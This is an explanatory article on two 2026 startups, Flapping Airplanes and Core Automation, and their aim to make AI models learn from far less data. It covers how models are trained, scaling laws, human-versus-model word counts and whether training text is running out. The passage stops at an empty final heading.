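# Flapping Airplanes and Core Automation: two 2026 startups trying to make AI learn from less data

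## How today's models are trained and what the two companies want to change

Flapping Airplanes and Core Automation are San Francisco research companies that want to build AI models that learn from far less data than today's models need. In late January 2026, *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* (The Decoder, 2026) reported that Flapping Airplanes had raised $180 million and that Core Automation, founded by former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek, was seeking $500 million to $1 billion. Flapping Airplanes has since raised another $1 billion at a reported valuation of $6 billion, but still had no product on sale in October 2026, according to *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026). The latest report on Core Automation is that it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in August to raise up to $500 million (Axios, 2026).

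Both companies want to improve data efficiency, which is how much capability a learner gains from a given amount of training data. Following one sentence through the training of a current language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, helps show where the companies hope to improve it.

### From a sentence to a released model

Before a language model reads text, a program cuts it into units called tokens. A token covers about three quarters of an English word on average, since short common words usually get one token each and longer or rarer words are split into pieces. The sentence "Seven boxes of six eggs hold 42 eggs." has only short words, so it comes to roughly nine tokens, counting the full stop.

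The tokens then enter a transformer as numbers. Google researchers introduced this neural network design in 2017, and nearly all leading language models use it. A neural network is a very long calculation whose outcome depends on its weights, adjustable numbers that set how strongly one part of the network affects another. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights and GPT-3 had 175 billion, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI publication Transformer. The transformer differs from other networks in its heavy use of attention, a step in which each token draws information from the others. In a model that writes text, a token can draw only on those that came before it. In "Seven boxes of six eggs hold", for example, the calculation at "hold" can use information from "seven" and "six". The model then gives every token in its vocabulary,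 including "42", a probability of coming next.

Pretraining, the first and largest stage, consists of making such predictions across a huge body of text and correcting them. The text already contains each next token, so developers can use scraped websites and digitized books without anyone labelling them. A loss function measures how wrong each prediction was, and the model is trained to reduce this number. For language models, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave the correct token, "42", a probability of 20%, the loss is 1.61; at 50% it would be 0.69, and at 2% it would be 3.91. The loss depends only on the correct token's probability, so a model that put the other 80% on "43" gets the same loss as one that put it on an unrelated word such as "bananas".

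Gradient descent is the method for bringing the loss down. For every weight, the training software works out the slope, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little, and then moves the weight slightly the other way. The rule, which mlfz's *Optimizing with gradient descent* gives in symbols, is in words:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

The learning rate is a small number that the developer picks. Suppose one weight is 0.5, the slope there is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01. The weight moves to 0.48, and the loss at "42" falls by about 0.04, from 1.61 to 1.57. The model now gives "42" a probability of about 21%, up from 20%. A real step changes all the weights at once and averages the slopes over many passages of text. With a suitable starting point and learning rate, the weights settle after repeated steps at a local minimum, where no small change to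 them lowers the loss further.

Training takes many small steps rather than learning the sentence in one large step, because the slope describes the loss only close to the current weights, and those weights also hold what the model learned from every other sentence. This is probably part of why training needs so much text, though it is hard to say how large a part.

A pretrained model can continue text, but that doesn't mean it can do a job well. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. At first the scores came mostly from people, who rewarded the answers they liked. Increasingly, developers use tasks with clear right answers, such as coding problems or mathematical proofs, and have a program mark them. The egg sentence, for example, becomes the question "How many eggs do seven boxes of six hold?"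 The model writes several attempts, the program checks whether each final answer is 42, and gradient descent makes the successful attempts more likely.

Transformer credits this kind of training with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use, but adds that most of what a model knows still comes from pretraining. This training also gives less feedback than pretraining, which produces a loss at every token. An attempt thousands of tokens long may get only a single right-or-wrong score, which doesn't show which step was wrong.

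Then the developer freezes the weights and releases the model. If a shopkeeper tells the model that the shop's boxes now hold ten eggs, it can work out that seven boxes hold 70, because the new fact is among the conversation's tokens, which the model can use through attention. But the conversation doesn't change the weights, so the model won't have the correction in a new conversation unless the shopkeeper repeats it or the software around the model has saved a note of it.

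### Where the two companies would change the recipe

According to The Decoder, Flapping Airplanes wants to try new loss functions, "possibly" a replacement for gradient descent, and some "weird, new ideas" that the article did not describe.

These changes differ greatly in size. A new loss function would leave the rest of the training process unchanged. If it penalized "bananas" more heavily than "43", for instance, gradient descent would still work, provided the loss still had a slope. (This is only an illustration; the company has not said what its loss functions would measure.) Doing without gradient descent is a much bigger change, because some other procedure would have to work out which of hundreds of billions of weights contributed to a wrong answer, and which way to move each of them. The founders' main reason for thinking that a better procedure exists is the human brain, which needs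 far less text and, in their view, learns by quite different algorithms.

Asher Spector, one of the three founders, also criticizes the reinforcement learning stage. TBPN Digest's *Flapping Airplanes raises $180M at $1.5B valuation to train human-level AI* (2026) summarizes an interview in which he called current practice inefficient and said it generalizes poorly, because developers mostly train a model on one task and then teach the next in isolation. If he is right, practice at counting eggs does little to help the model learn its next task, and developers pay to train each new skill separately.

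Core Automation plans to change more of the steps. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation* reports that the company is developing learning algorithms that go beyond pretraining and reinforcement learning, and architectures meant to scale better than the transformer. *前OpenAI研究副总裁：人类研究员的时间还剩2年*, 许's Chinese summary of an interview with Tworek, lists as a main point that large-scale reinforcement learning is necessary for reaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full breadth of human ability. So Tworek presumably wants to build on reinforcement learning rather than drop it.

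In the same interview, Tworek was more critical of the transformer, which he called the bottleneck to faster progress. He said it had remained dominant because alternatives were hard to code, and testing one at scale took computing power and staff that large laboratories preferred to use on the safer choice. It is less clear what it would mean for a new design to "scale better". The design could need less text or less computation to reach the same loss, but not necessarily both.

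According to 许, Tworek's guiding aim is to replace the frozen release with a model that learns at "test time", while people are using it, from its exchanges with them. This is usually called continual learning, which means learning from new experience after release without losing earlier learning. Such a model would still retain the shopkeeper's correction about the ten-egg boxes the next day. With ordinary gradient descent, the hard part is keeping the earlier learning, because the steps that store the correction can overwrite older knowledge. This failure is known as catastrophic forgetting.

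Core Automation wants models to need less data and to keep learning after release, but these are separate goals. Waymo's robotaxi software learns from experience, as Transformer points out, but it has had more than 200 million miles of real driving and billions of simulated miles, many times what a human driver needs. Conversely, a model could master a language from a small library and still be unable to learn anything after release.

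Other new companies want to change different parts of the training process. AMI Labs, the startup of Meta's former chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, wants models that predict a compressed description of the world instead of raw words or pixels. Ineffable Intelligence, founded by David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind, wants its models to learn by trial and error from the start, without human text. All of them are trying to replace a method that still works. Transformer found little hard evidence that making today's models bigger will stop improving them any time soon, so a replacement has to overtake models that are still getting better.

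### How much weight the sources bear

Neither company appears to have published the learning algorithm it is working on. Public information about their plans comes from the companies, their investors and the press.

*Flapping Airplanes*, an entry in the startup directory startups.gallery, repeats the company's hope for models that think at the level of humans "without ingesting half the internet". A company's own description is good evidence of its goal but very weak evidence that the goal is achievable, and this one contains no algorithm or results.

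The investors' essays need more care because the writers' firms have stakes in what they praise. In *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes*, Sequoia's Cahn asserts that data, not computing power, now limits AI, a claim that needs support from someone without a stake. GV's *Better Wings* attacks what it calls "scale orthodoxy", the belief that more computing power and data will be enough, but gives no technical detail.

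Still, the essays are useful where the investors admit something awkward, since they have little reason to make it up. Cahn writes that a research-first approach should make many bets that are each unlikely to work, and that some projects may take five to ten years. Index Ventures' *Taking Flight* praises the freedom to work "without being locked into a single technical path from day one". These statements suggest that in January Flapping Airplanes had a problem it wanted to solve but no settled method. If so, the new loss functions and the possible move away from gradient descent are best read as candidate methods.

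Tworek's goal at Core Automation is a model that needs 100 times less data. The Information reported the figure in an article about the company's fundraising, and The Decoder repeated it. Nobody has built such a model yet, and the published figure comes without a baseline model or set of tasks for comparison. Tworek's remarks about the transformer come from a summary in another language, and Spector's remarks about reinforcement learning come from a third party's digest, so the general meaning of both is more reliable than the exact wording.

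The money figures are firmer, though they also come from different sources. EconoTimes' *Flapping Airplanes Raises $1 Billion; Bloomberg Reports $6 Billion Valuation* (2026) attributes the $1 billion figure to the company and the valuation to Bloomberg. Core Automation's filing lists the maximum the company is seeking, and it may raise less. A large round shows that investors thought the idea was worth funding, but it takes experiments to show whether a model can learn as much from a hundredth of the text. Most of the public experiments come from researchers outside both companies, who were testing their own methods.

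## How data efficiency is measured and how models compare with people

Tworek's target of 100 times less data means little without a set level of ability that both models have to reach. If learner A needs D tokens to reach a certain test score and learner B needs only D/k, then B is k times as data-efficient as A at that score. For example, if A needs 10 billion tokens to get 70% of a set of grammar questions right and B needs 500 million, k is 20.

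### Why k is not a single number

The same two learners can have a very different k at another score. B might need half as much text as A to reach 60% but a twentieth as much to reach 70%. If B can reach 90% and A can't with any amount of text, k has no finite value at that score.

Unlike language models, children seem to learn more from each hour of speech as they get older. The psychologist Michael Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, fitted a statistical model to parents' reports on the vocabulary of 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months. In this model, the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to the child's age raised to a power, κ. If children learned equally from every hour of speech, κ would be 1, and the odds would double when the child's age doubled. Frank estimated κ at between 10.6 and 13.3. At 10.6, the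 odds double when the child gets 7% older.

Frank then trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard, and got values of κ close to 1. So a child's advantage over such a model probably widens as both get more data, and a k measured early in childhood would be too low for a three-year-old. The evidence is a statistical fit to parents' reports, not an experiment, and some of the acceleration may come from children talking more rather than knowing more words.

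How much data a model needs also depends on the task. In *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Je and Raffel (2025) gave one of Meta's Llama models extra training on 30 specialized tasks, using between 50 and 5,000 examples of each. Accuracy rose with as few as 50 examples on some tasks but barely moved on others until the model had seen many more. They tested only one learner, so their results don't give a k. But k seems unlikely to be the same on all 30 tasks, because that would require a second learner's data needs to rise and fall in exact proportion to the Llama model's.

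Researchers comparing two training methods usually measure k through the loss. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers train a reference method on several amounts of data and fit a curve to the resulting losses. The curve shows how much data the reference method would need to match the loss of the method they are testing. This amount is the tested method's "effective data", and k is the ratio of two methods' effective data.

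The result depends on the curve fitted to the baseline runs. According to *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), the two properties that matter are how steeply the loss falls and the level at which it flattens out. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), a new method trained on 300 million distinct tokens did as well as the baseline curve predicts for 384.5 million, so k was 1.28. Other curves fitted to the same 20 baseline runs gave quite different values of k, including one below 1 at 100 million tokens. The differences generally shrank as the amount of data grew.

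### What a 100-fold gain does to the loss

Curves like these usually come from a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and its training data. The best-known one appeared in DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can be sure which word comes next. The term A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from its limited training. DeepMind trained more than 400 models to estimate the constants, and then used its findings to build a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens. The formula is therefore often called the Chinchilla law. With the constants as DeepMind printed them, it reads:

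L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

These constants are now mainly of historical interest. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a chart in DeepMind's paper and found that the printed formula fitted them badly. DeepMind's fitting software had stopped too early. The paper had also rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which is enough to inflate the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The re-fit by Besiroglu and colleagues, who work at the research institute Epoch AI, is:

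L = 1.82 + 482.0/N^0.35 + 2,085.4/D^0.37

A learner that is 100 times as efficient gets from D tokens what the reference learner gets from 100D, so its data term is smaller by a factor of 100^b. That factor is about 3.6 with DeepMind's b of 0.28 and about 5.4 with Epoch AI's unrounded 0.3658. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the law to a different collection of web text and got an exponent of 0.353, which gives a factor of 5.1. These factors are far below 100 because each extra token helps less than the one before.

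For Chinchilla, the re-fit predicts a loss of 1.97, of which 0.075 comes from limited data. A 100-fold gain in data efficiency would cut that part to 0.014 and the total to 1.91. The probability the model typically assigns to the correct next token would rise from 13.9% to 14.8%.

That looks like very little, but small differences in loss can go with large differences in ability. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had four times as many weights as Chinchilla and about a quarter of the text. The re-fit puts its loss only 0.02 above Chinchilla's. Yet Gopher scored 60.0% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and Chinchilla scored 67.6%. (DeepMind had also changed the optimizer and the tokenizer, so the balance of weights and text may not explain the whole difference.)

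The same 100-fold gain lowers the predicted loss more when text is scarce. At 10 billion tokens, the data term in the re-fit is 0.46, and the gain would cut it by 0.37. At 20 trillion tokens, the term is already below 0.03, so the gain could cut it by no more than that.

The formula also shows how extra computation can look like data efficiency. A model with four times Chinchilla's weights should reach the same loss of 1.97 with about 540 billion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion. That makes k equal to 2.6 with no change in the learning algorithm, but it takes roughly 55% more computation. Even an infinitely large model would need about 190 billion tokens, so size alone can't raise k above 7.4 at this loss, far short of a 100-fold gain.

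That limit depends on the formula's accuracy, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions get worse the further it extrapolates to larger training runs. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues point out in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) that the formula also assumes every training token is new. Developers with little text can use more computation to train on it repeatedly, which helps up to a point and then becomes counterproductive. A claimed k therefore needs a stated computing budget as well as a score and a task.

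### Counting the words

According to The Decoder, Flapping Airplanes estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models. The article doesn't explain how the company reached this estimate, but dividing the amount of text a model trains on by the amount of language a child encounters gives a figure to compare it with.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) is a convenient model for this comparison because NVIDIA released training data and the recipe along with it. NVIDIA pretrained it on 20 trillion tokens, or about 15 trillion words at three quarters of a word per token. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, used 33 trillion tokens, or about 25 trillion words, for the larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The conversion is rough because these collections include computer code and many languages, and because tokenizers differ. *Motif 3* (2026) reports a training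 set of 12.5 trillion tokens that would come to more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenizers it considered, a difference too small to matter much here.

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of words a child hears at 2 million to 7 million a year, including overheard speech. That comes to between 24 million and 84 million words by age 12, which the paper rounds up to 100 million. Separate recordings in *Growing Up in a Digital World* give a fairly similar figure. The 84 two-year-olds recorded heard an average of 17,267 adult words a day, which would come to 76 million over twelve years. The child in the most talkative home heard about eight times as many words as the child in the quietest.

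*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) gives wider bounds. Frank estimates that children hear between 100,000 and 1 million words a month, and that a keen reader takes in about 10 million more a year. At these rates, a 12-year-old has taken in between about 14 million words, with no reading, and 214 million, with keen reading from age five. Frank's rough upper bound for a 20-year-old who reads a lot is 400 million.

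| Person | Words heard or read | *Nemotron 3 Ultra*: times as many | *DeepSeek-V4*, larger model: times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 12, Frank's lower bound | 14 million | 1,000,000 | 1,700,000 |
| Age 12, Warstadt and colleagues' low figure | 24 million | 625,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Age 12, Warstadt and colleagues' rounded figure | 100 million | 150,000 | 250,000 |
| Age 12, Frank's upper bound with reading | 214 million | 70,000 | 120,000 |
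| Age 20, Frank's upper bound with reading | 400 million | 38,000 | 62,000 |

So the company's range is about right as a comparison of how much text models and people receive. But it isn't k, because nobody has fixed a score for both to reach. The 20 trillion tokens are what NVIDIA chose to use, not the minimum a model would need to match a 12-year-old. Chinchilla, in 2022, had about 10,000 times a child's 100 million words, and DeepSeek's model has 250,000 times as many. The ratio grew 24-fold in four years because developers used more text to get better models, not because training methods got worse. Published estimates of the gap have also risen, from three or four factors of ten in the first BabyLM findings to five or six in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024).

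Estimating k at a matched score requires a task that both a child and a model can do. Frank's 2023 article suggests handling a new task from an explanation. A five-year-old who has heard between 6 million and 60 million words can learn the rules of a new board game, while language models trained on that much text can't take on new tasks at all. GPT-3, an early model that could do so to some degree, had about 500 billion tokens, or 375 billion words. Dividing gives a k of roughly 6,000 to 60,000, which is below the company's range. This estimate is crude, because GPT-3 may have had more text than it needed for this ability, and following a prompt is not the same task as learning a board game.

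On other tests the gap looks much smaller. In the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on child-sized amounts of text, the best entries outscored a model trained on trillions of words. These were the organizers' own tests, and most covered grammar and language understanding. *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition* reports that those entries could not produce and understand simple questions, which children can do by age two. It also points out that the contest limited the amount of text but not the number of times a model could go through it.

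### What a word count leaves out

Unlike a language model, a newborn doesn't start from random weights. Frank's 2023 article gives evolution as one possible reason for children's efficiency. Infants may be born with some grasp of objects, agents and events, or with brains wired to acquire it quickly. This doesn't change the gap in words, since the child still hears only 100 million of them, but it weakens the inference that Flapping Airplanes draws from the gap. If evolution accounts for much of children's efficiency, the brain is no proof that a better learning rule could learn from 100 million words from a blank start, and the company may have to find a good starting structure too.

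Evolution can't have supplied everything, though. The human genome has about three billion letters, which fit in less than a gigabyte, so it can't hold anything close to 15 trillion words of knowledge, although a short set of instructions for wiring a brain might still save a great deal of learning. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) notes that writing is only about 5,000 years old. Every child has to learn it from someone, and evolution has hardly had time to prepare people for reading, let alone for tax law or Python. Evolution probably accounts for a large part of how easily children learn to talk, but for much less of how people learn from books.

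Children also see, touch and act, which is a stronger objection to the number. Fifteen trillion words take up about 90 terabytes at six characters each, counting the space. A child who is awake for 14 hours a day has been awake for about 220 million seconds by age 12. If the senses deliver more than 0.4 megabytes a second, about the rate of an ordinary online video, the child has received more raw data than the model. The gap may therefore vanish or even reverse when measured in bytes.

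Bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn, however. Most of what a child sees is the same few rooms and faces, and children born blind still learn to talk. *Reading Without a Reader* treats all such comparisons as rough illustrations, accurate to within a factor of ten at best. The gap in text remains in full, though there may be no gap in total experience. The important question for the two companies is how much of the child's efficiency with words depends on the other senses and on talking with people who respond. If most of it does, a new algorithm that learns only from text won't reproduce it.

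The last difficulty is that the model's training text covers more subjects than any 12-year-old or adult knows. NVIDIA's text includes computer code, academic papers, mathematics, American regulations, millions of summaries of court cases, and material in 11 languages besides English. Suppose, generously, that the model has learned what 1,000 adult specialists know between them, and that no two of them ever read or heard the same thing. At 400 million words each, the specialists would have taken in 400 billion words. The model's 15 trillion is only about 38 times as many.

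Real specialists share most of their everyday language and schooling, so 38 is too low. It's hard to say by how much, partly because a model may also get better at one subject by reading about another. But breadth can't be the whole explanation, because models trained on narrower text have also struggled. Frank's GPT-2 models learned only from speech to children, and they still didn't speed up as children do. The BabyLM entries that struggled with simple questions had also trained on a much narrower range of text than NVIDIA's model, more than half of it transcribed or scripted speech. Breadth could plausibly account for a factor of roughly 1,000, which would leave a gap of tens or hundreds for an adult and a larger one for a child.

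### The companies' targets on the same scale

Both companies' figures for their own models are modest compared with the gap in raw word count. Tworek's target is 100-fold. Asher Spector and his brother Ben, who founded Flapping Airplanes with Aidan Smith, used 1,000-fold as an example in a talk in spring 2026. Index Ventures, an investor in Flapping Airplanes, says only "orders of magnitude". The table applies each multiple to a model that would otherwise need 20 trillion tokens, and includes the low and high ends of Flapping Airplanes' estimate for people.

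| Multiple | Tokens needed instead of 20 trillion | Data term shrinks by, b = 0.28 | Data term shrinks by, b = 0.3658 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (Core Automation's target) | 200 billion | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| 1,000 (the Spectors' example) | 20 billion | 6.9 | 12.5 |
| 100,000 (people, low estimate) | 200 million | 25 | 67 |
| 1,000,000 (people, high estimate) | 20 million | 48 | 157 |

If Core Automation reached its target, it could match a current model by training on 150 billion words. That is less than half of the text used to train GPT-3, but still 1,500 times what a child takes in by age 12. A model 1,000 times as data-efficient as current ones would need 15 billion words, or 150 times the child's total.

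If word count is the right measure, both startups could therefore meet their own goals and still be far from human efficiency. But if breadth accounts for most of the gap and only a factor of 38 remains, as the comparison with the 1,000 specialists suggests, a 100-fold gain would make a model more efficient than people. The human brain would then no longer show that Core Automation's target is possible, and the evidence would have to come from experiments with machines.

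## Whether a shortage of data limits AI progress

Both companies are betting that a better learning algorithm is now worth more than a larger training run. Cahn, whose firm Sequoia has invested in Flapping Airplanes, makes the clearest case for that bet. He bases his claim about data on a shortage of text: "There is only one Internet, and we've run out of it." Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

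1. Models become more capable as they train on more data.
2. Developers have used nearly all the text worth training on.
3. Other kinds of data can't make up for the missing text.
4. Therefore, finding better learning algorithms is worth more than paying for larger training runs.

Cahn never states the third premise, and his essay doesn't mention synthetic data or reinforcement learning. But the conclusion depends on that premise, because a developer who can replace the missing text can keep scaling.

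Cahn presents the choice as between scaling and research. Supporters of scaling want to spend as much as the economy can bear on making today's models larger. A company run on that view prioritizes the size of its computer cluster and prefers projects that produce results in a year or two. Supporters of research think artificial general intelligence is still two or three breakthroughs away. Cahn grants that the camps overlap, since research needs chips too and a breakthrough makes each chip more useful. He also worries that scaling draws talented people away from doctoral research, which could delay the breakthroughs.

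### Each extra token helps less

Scaling laws predict that more training data improves a model, though with shrinking returns. Under Epoch AI's re-fit of the Chinchilla law, going from 20 trillion to 300 trillion tokens would lower the loss by only about 0.018. The predicted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla is close to that, and their exam scores differed clearly, so the extra text could still be useful. The law is only a rough guide at this scale.

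The quality and coverage of data also matter, as well as the amount. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from the research organization Forethought, distinguishes these three kinds of shortage. A developer may have too few examples of a skill, only poor ones, or none at all.

Better cleaning can improve data quality. In *FLUX* (2026), a company preprint about processing web pages, a model with 3 billion weights needed 39 billion tokens of the company's cleaned text to match one trained on 60 billion tokens from DCLM, an established open collection. That is a k of about 1.5 with no change to the learning algorithm. However, one of the company's filters favors pages that resemble practice questions from the nine benchmarks used for evaluation, so part of the gain may be specific to those benchmarks.

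Poor coverage is harder to fix with more of the same text. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models with up to 8 billion weights on at least a trillion tokens each and then gave them a small puzzle. Three sentences state three people's birth years, three more each say that another person was born in the same year as one of those three, and a question follows. The largest transformers got about 50% when the puzzle stood alone, compared with 33% for random guessing, but most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of background text were added. Allen-Zhu recommends including examples of such reasoning early in pretraining, which would take far less text than another trillion tokens of web pages.

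### How much text is left

*Will we run out of data?*, a 2024 Epoch AI study by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, gives the best-known estimate of the text supply. It puts the stock of public human-written text at 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The figure counts only text good enough for training and allows for using the same text several times. The study's 80% confidence interval for when models will be using all of it is 2026 to 2032.

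The projected date depends partly on how many people will use a model. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so a developer with many customers may train one on much more text than would be best for the training budget alone. Epoch AI calls this overtraining. If developers use five times the usual ratio of text to weights, the projected date is 2027. At 100 times the usual ratio, it was 2025. Meta had already trained one of its Llama 3 models at ten times the usual ratio.

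Forecasts of this kind have been wrong before. In 2022, the same group expected developers to run out of high-quality text by 2024. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could teach a model more than books and scientific papers, which raised the estimate of usable text fivefold. They also found that models can reuse text with little harm, up to about four passes according to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), which raised the estimate by another factor of two to five. Both increases came from better use of existing text, and researchers may find further ways to improve it.

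Epoch AI's 2025 update, *AI in 2030*, kept the range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. It concluded that the largest training runs could use all public human text before 2030, but that data in general would not run out by then. Google DeepMind, which commissioned the report, has a stake in scaling, just as Sequoia has a stake in the alternative, but Epoch AI states that the conclusions are its own.

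Figures from 2026 suggest that Cahn is a few years early. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens are about a ninth of the central estimate of 300 trillion. Without the allowance for reuse, the estimate falls to between 60 trillion and 150 trillion distinct tokens, and DeepSeek's total is between a fifth and a little over half of that. Epoch AI found that training sets had grown 2.7-fold a year. At that pace, DeepSeek's total would reach 300 trillion in a little over two years, though other laboratories may be using more data without having published their totals.

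An estimate based on computing power gives a similar date. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that the stock of text could support a training run of 5 × 10^28 calculations, if the developer balanced text and model size to get the most from its computing budget. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27 calculations to train, about a fiftieth as many, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, who cites the New York Times. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading models grows about fivefold a year, so a run of 5 × 10^28 calculations would come in roughly two and a half years.

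Still, a shortage can slow progress before the data runs out. Forethought thinks that limits on the quantity and quality of text already reduce the gains from larger pretraining runs. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) starts from the same concern, that computing power is growing faster than the supply of data. Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, told Semafor in 2024 that the internet was growing by about 7% a year while training sets were growing by 200%. If training sets kept growing at anything like that rate, a stock at the top of Epoch AI's range would delay exhaustion by only a few years.

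The other half of Cahn's claim, that computing power is not the bottleneck, is weaker. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes an earlier pause in the growth of pretraining to a chip shortage and the discovery of cheaper ways to improve models. It estimates that training a model with 100 times GPT-4's computation would have required running 800,000 NVIDIA H100 chips for months, when OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs in total. Flapping Airplanes has since put more emphasis on chips.

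Villalobos and colleagues noted in 2024 that laboratories spent far more on computing power than on data, and expected that to reverse if data became the bottleneck. AI companies still spend more on computing power, at tens of billions of dollars a year compared with billions on outside data, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. The gap narrows if, as some guess, about a fifth of the computing is used to produce data. Low spending also doesn't prove that data is plentiful, since a company can't buy data that nobody has recorded.

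### What laboratories use instead

Developers can buy text that isn't freely available. Fortune (2024) described deals for text from Reddit and news publishers. In July 2026, TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* reported that AI companies were buying used books in orders of 1,000 to 1 million. These purchases probably improve the quality of training data more than they increase its quantity. A million books of 100,000 words each contain about 130 billion tokens, less than 1% of what NVIDIA used for Nemotron 3 Ultra. Companies also pay experts to record work that would otherwise produce no usable data. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations, according to Forethought.

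Synthetic data, or training text written by a model, can be far more plentiful. A model may rewrite web pages more clearly, or invent mathematics problems and keep only those whose answers are found to be correct. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's models were already producing about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, or more than 36 trillion a year. It is harder to produce text that the next model can learn something from. Forethought notes that purely synthetic training sets often do worse than those that include some human writing.

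NVIDIA compared several collections of training text by training a model with 8 billion weights on a trillion tokens from each. Allen-Zhu reports that the model trained on NVIDIA's own collection, Nemotron-CC, which combines filtering with rewriting by a language model, averaged 3 points higher across benchmarks than the one trained on DCLM and 7 points higher than the one trained on FineWeb-Edu. Those two collections were filtered but not rewritten. The filters also differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the synthetic text.

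Allen-Zhu then used Nemotron-CC to train a slightly modified transformer, which matched Meta's Llama 3.1 model of the same size with a fifteenth of the training tokens. That is a k of 15 without a new learning algorithm. The modification alone saved about 30% of the tokens, so better data and careful tuning probably account for most of the rest. However, the token count excludes the text used to train the rewriting model. Tworek's target of 100 times less data is ambiguous in the same way, because a company could reach it much more easily if the text used to produce its synthetic data didn't count.

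Reinforcement learning turns computing power into data more directly. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek needed only tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and answers to train its R1 model to reason, and that the model generated trillions of tokens while attempting them, or something like 100,000 for each human-written token. Developers also build environments, such as simulated workplaces or games with a built-in score, where a model can practise the same task millions of times. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself.

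People still have to build these environments and make sure the score rewards the right thing. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs makes environments for leading AI developers, told Transformer that expertise is the main limit. His company is building tasks that train models to resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read, and very few people know enough about such attacks to help. He warned that scaling up too quickly would only produce "slop".

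Two more substitutes could postpone the shortage. Images and video might enlarge the public stock tenfold or more by Epoch AI's count, although it is unclear how much they would teach a model about anything else. Developers can also make models larger without adding text. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that this could bring as much improvement as about 100 times more computation before it stopped helping. The third premise is therefore too strong as a general claim, because substitutes can replace a great deal of text, especially where a program can check the answers.

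### Models kept improving

The best evidence against a general data bottleneck is that models built with current methods improved sharply through 2026. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced a test that is useful for tracking this improvement. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed to its 2,500 questions, which cover more than a hundred subjects. One question is about how many paired tendons a particular small bone supports in hummingbirds. The organizers rejected any question that leading models could already answer, and the best model in the original paper scored 8%.

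Scores then rose quickly. *ReThinker* (2026) gives about 25% for xAI's Grok 4 on the text-only questions, and *Watson & Holmes* (2026) gives about 38% for the top model on the public leaderboard early in the year. A separate web guide, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, lists 56.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview without tools and 64.7% when it could search the web and run code. In November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 74.2% with tools.

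Some of this rise is less impressive than it looks. The first scores were low by design, because the organizers had removed the questions that models could answer. Most of the questions are also public, so answers can leak into later training text or turn up in a web search. Anthropic blocked known sources of answers in its test of Mythos Preview and had another model look for cheating. Tools raised that model's score by only 8 points, far too little to explain a rise of 66. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers at Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 53%, their highest at the time, even though it refused 9% of the questions.

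Progress also went beyond exam questions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and, in 30 hours, wrote out the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check line by line.

Text may still be scarce. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* notes that many people thought progress was slowing in 2024, just before reinforcement learning produced large gains in reasoning. Forethought thinks that a shortage of good internet text held back progress in 2025, but that reinforcement learning made up for it. If that is right, Cahn was correct that pretraining faces a real limit but wrong to treat it as a limit on AI as a whole.

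### Where data and grading are both scarce

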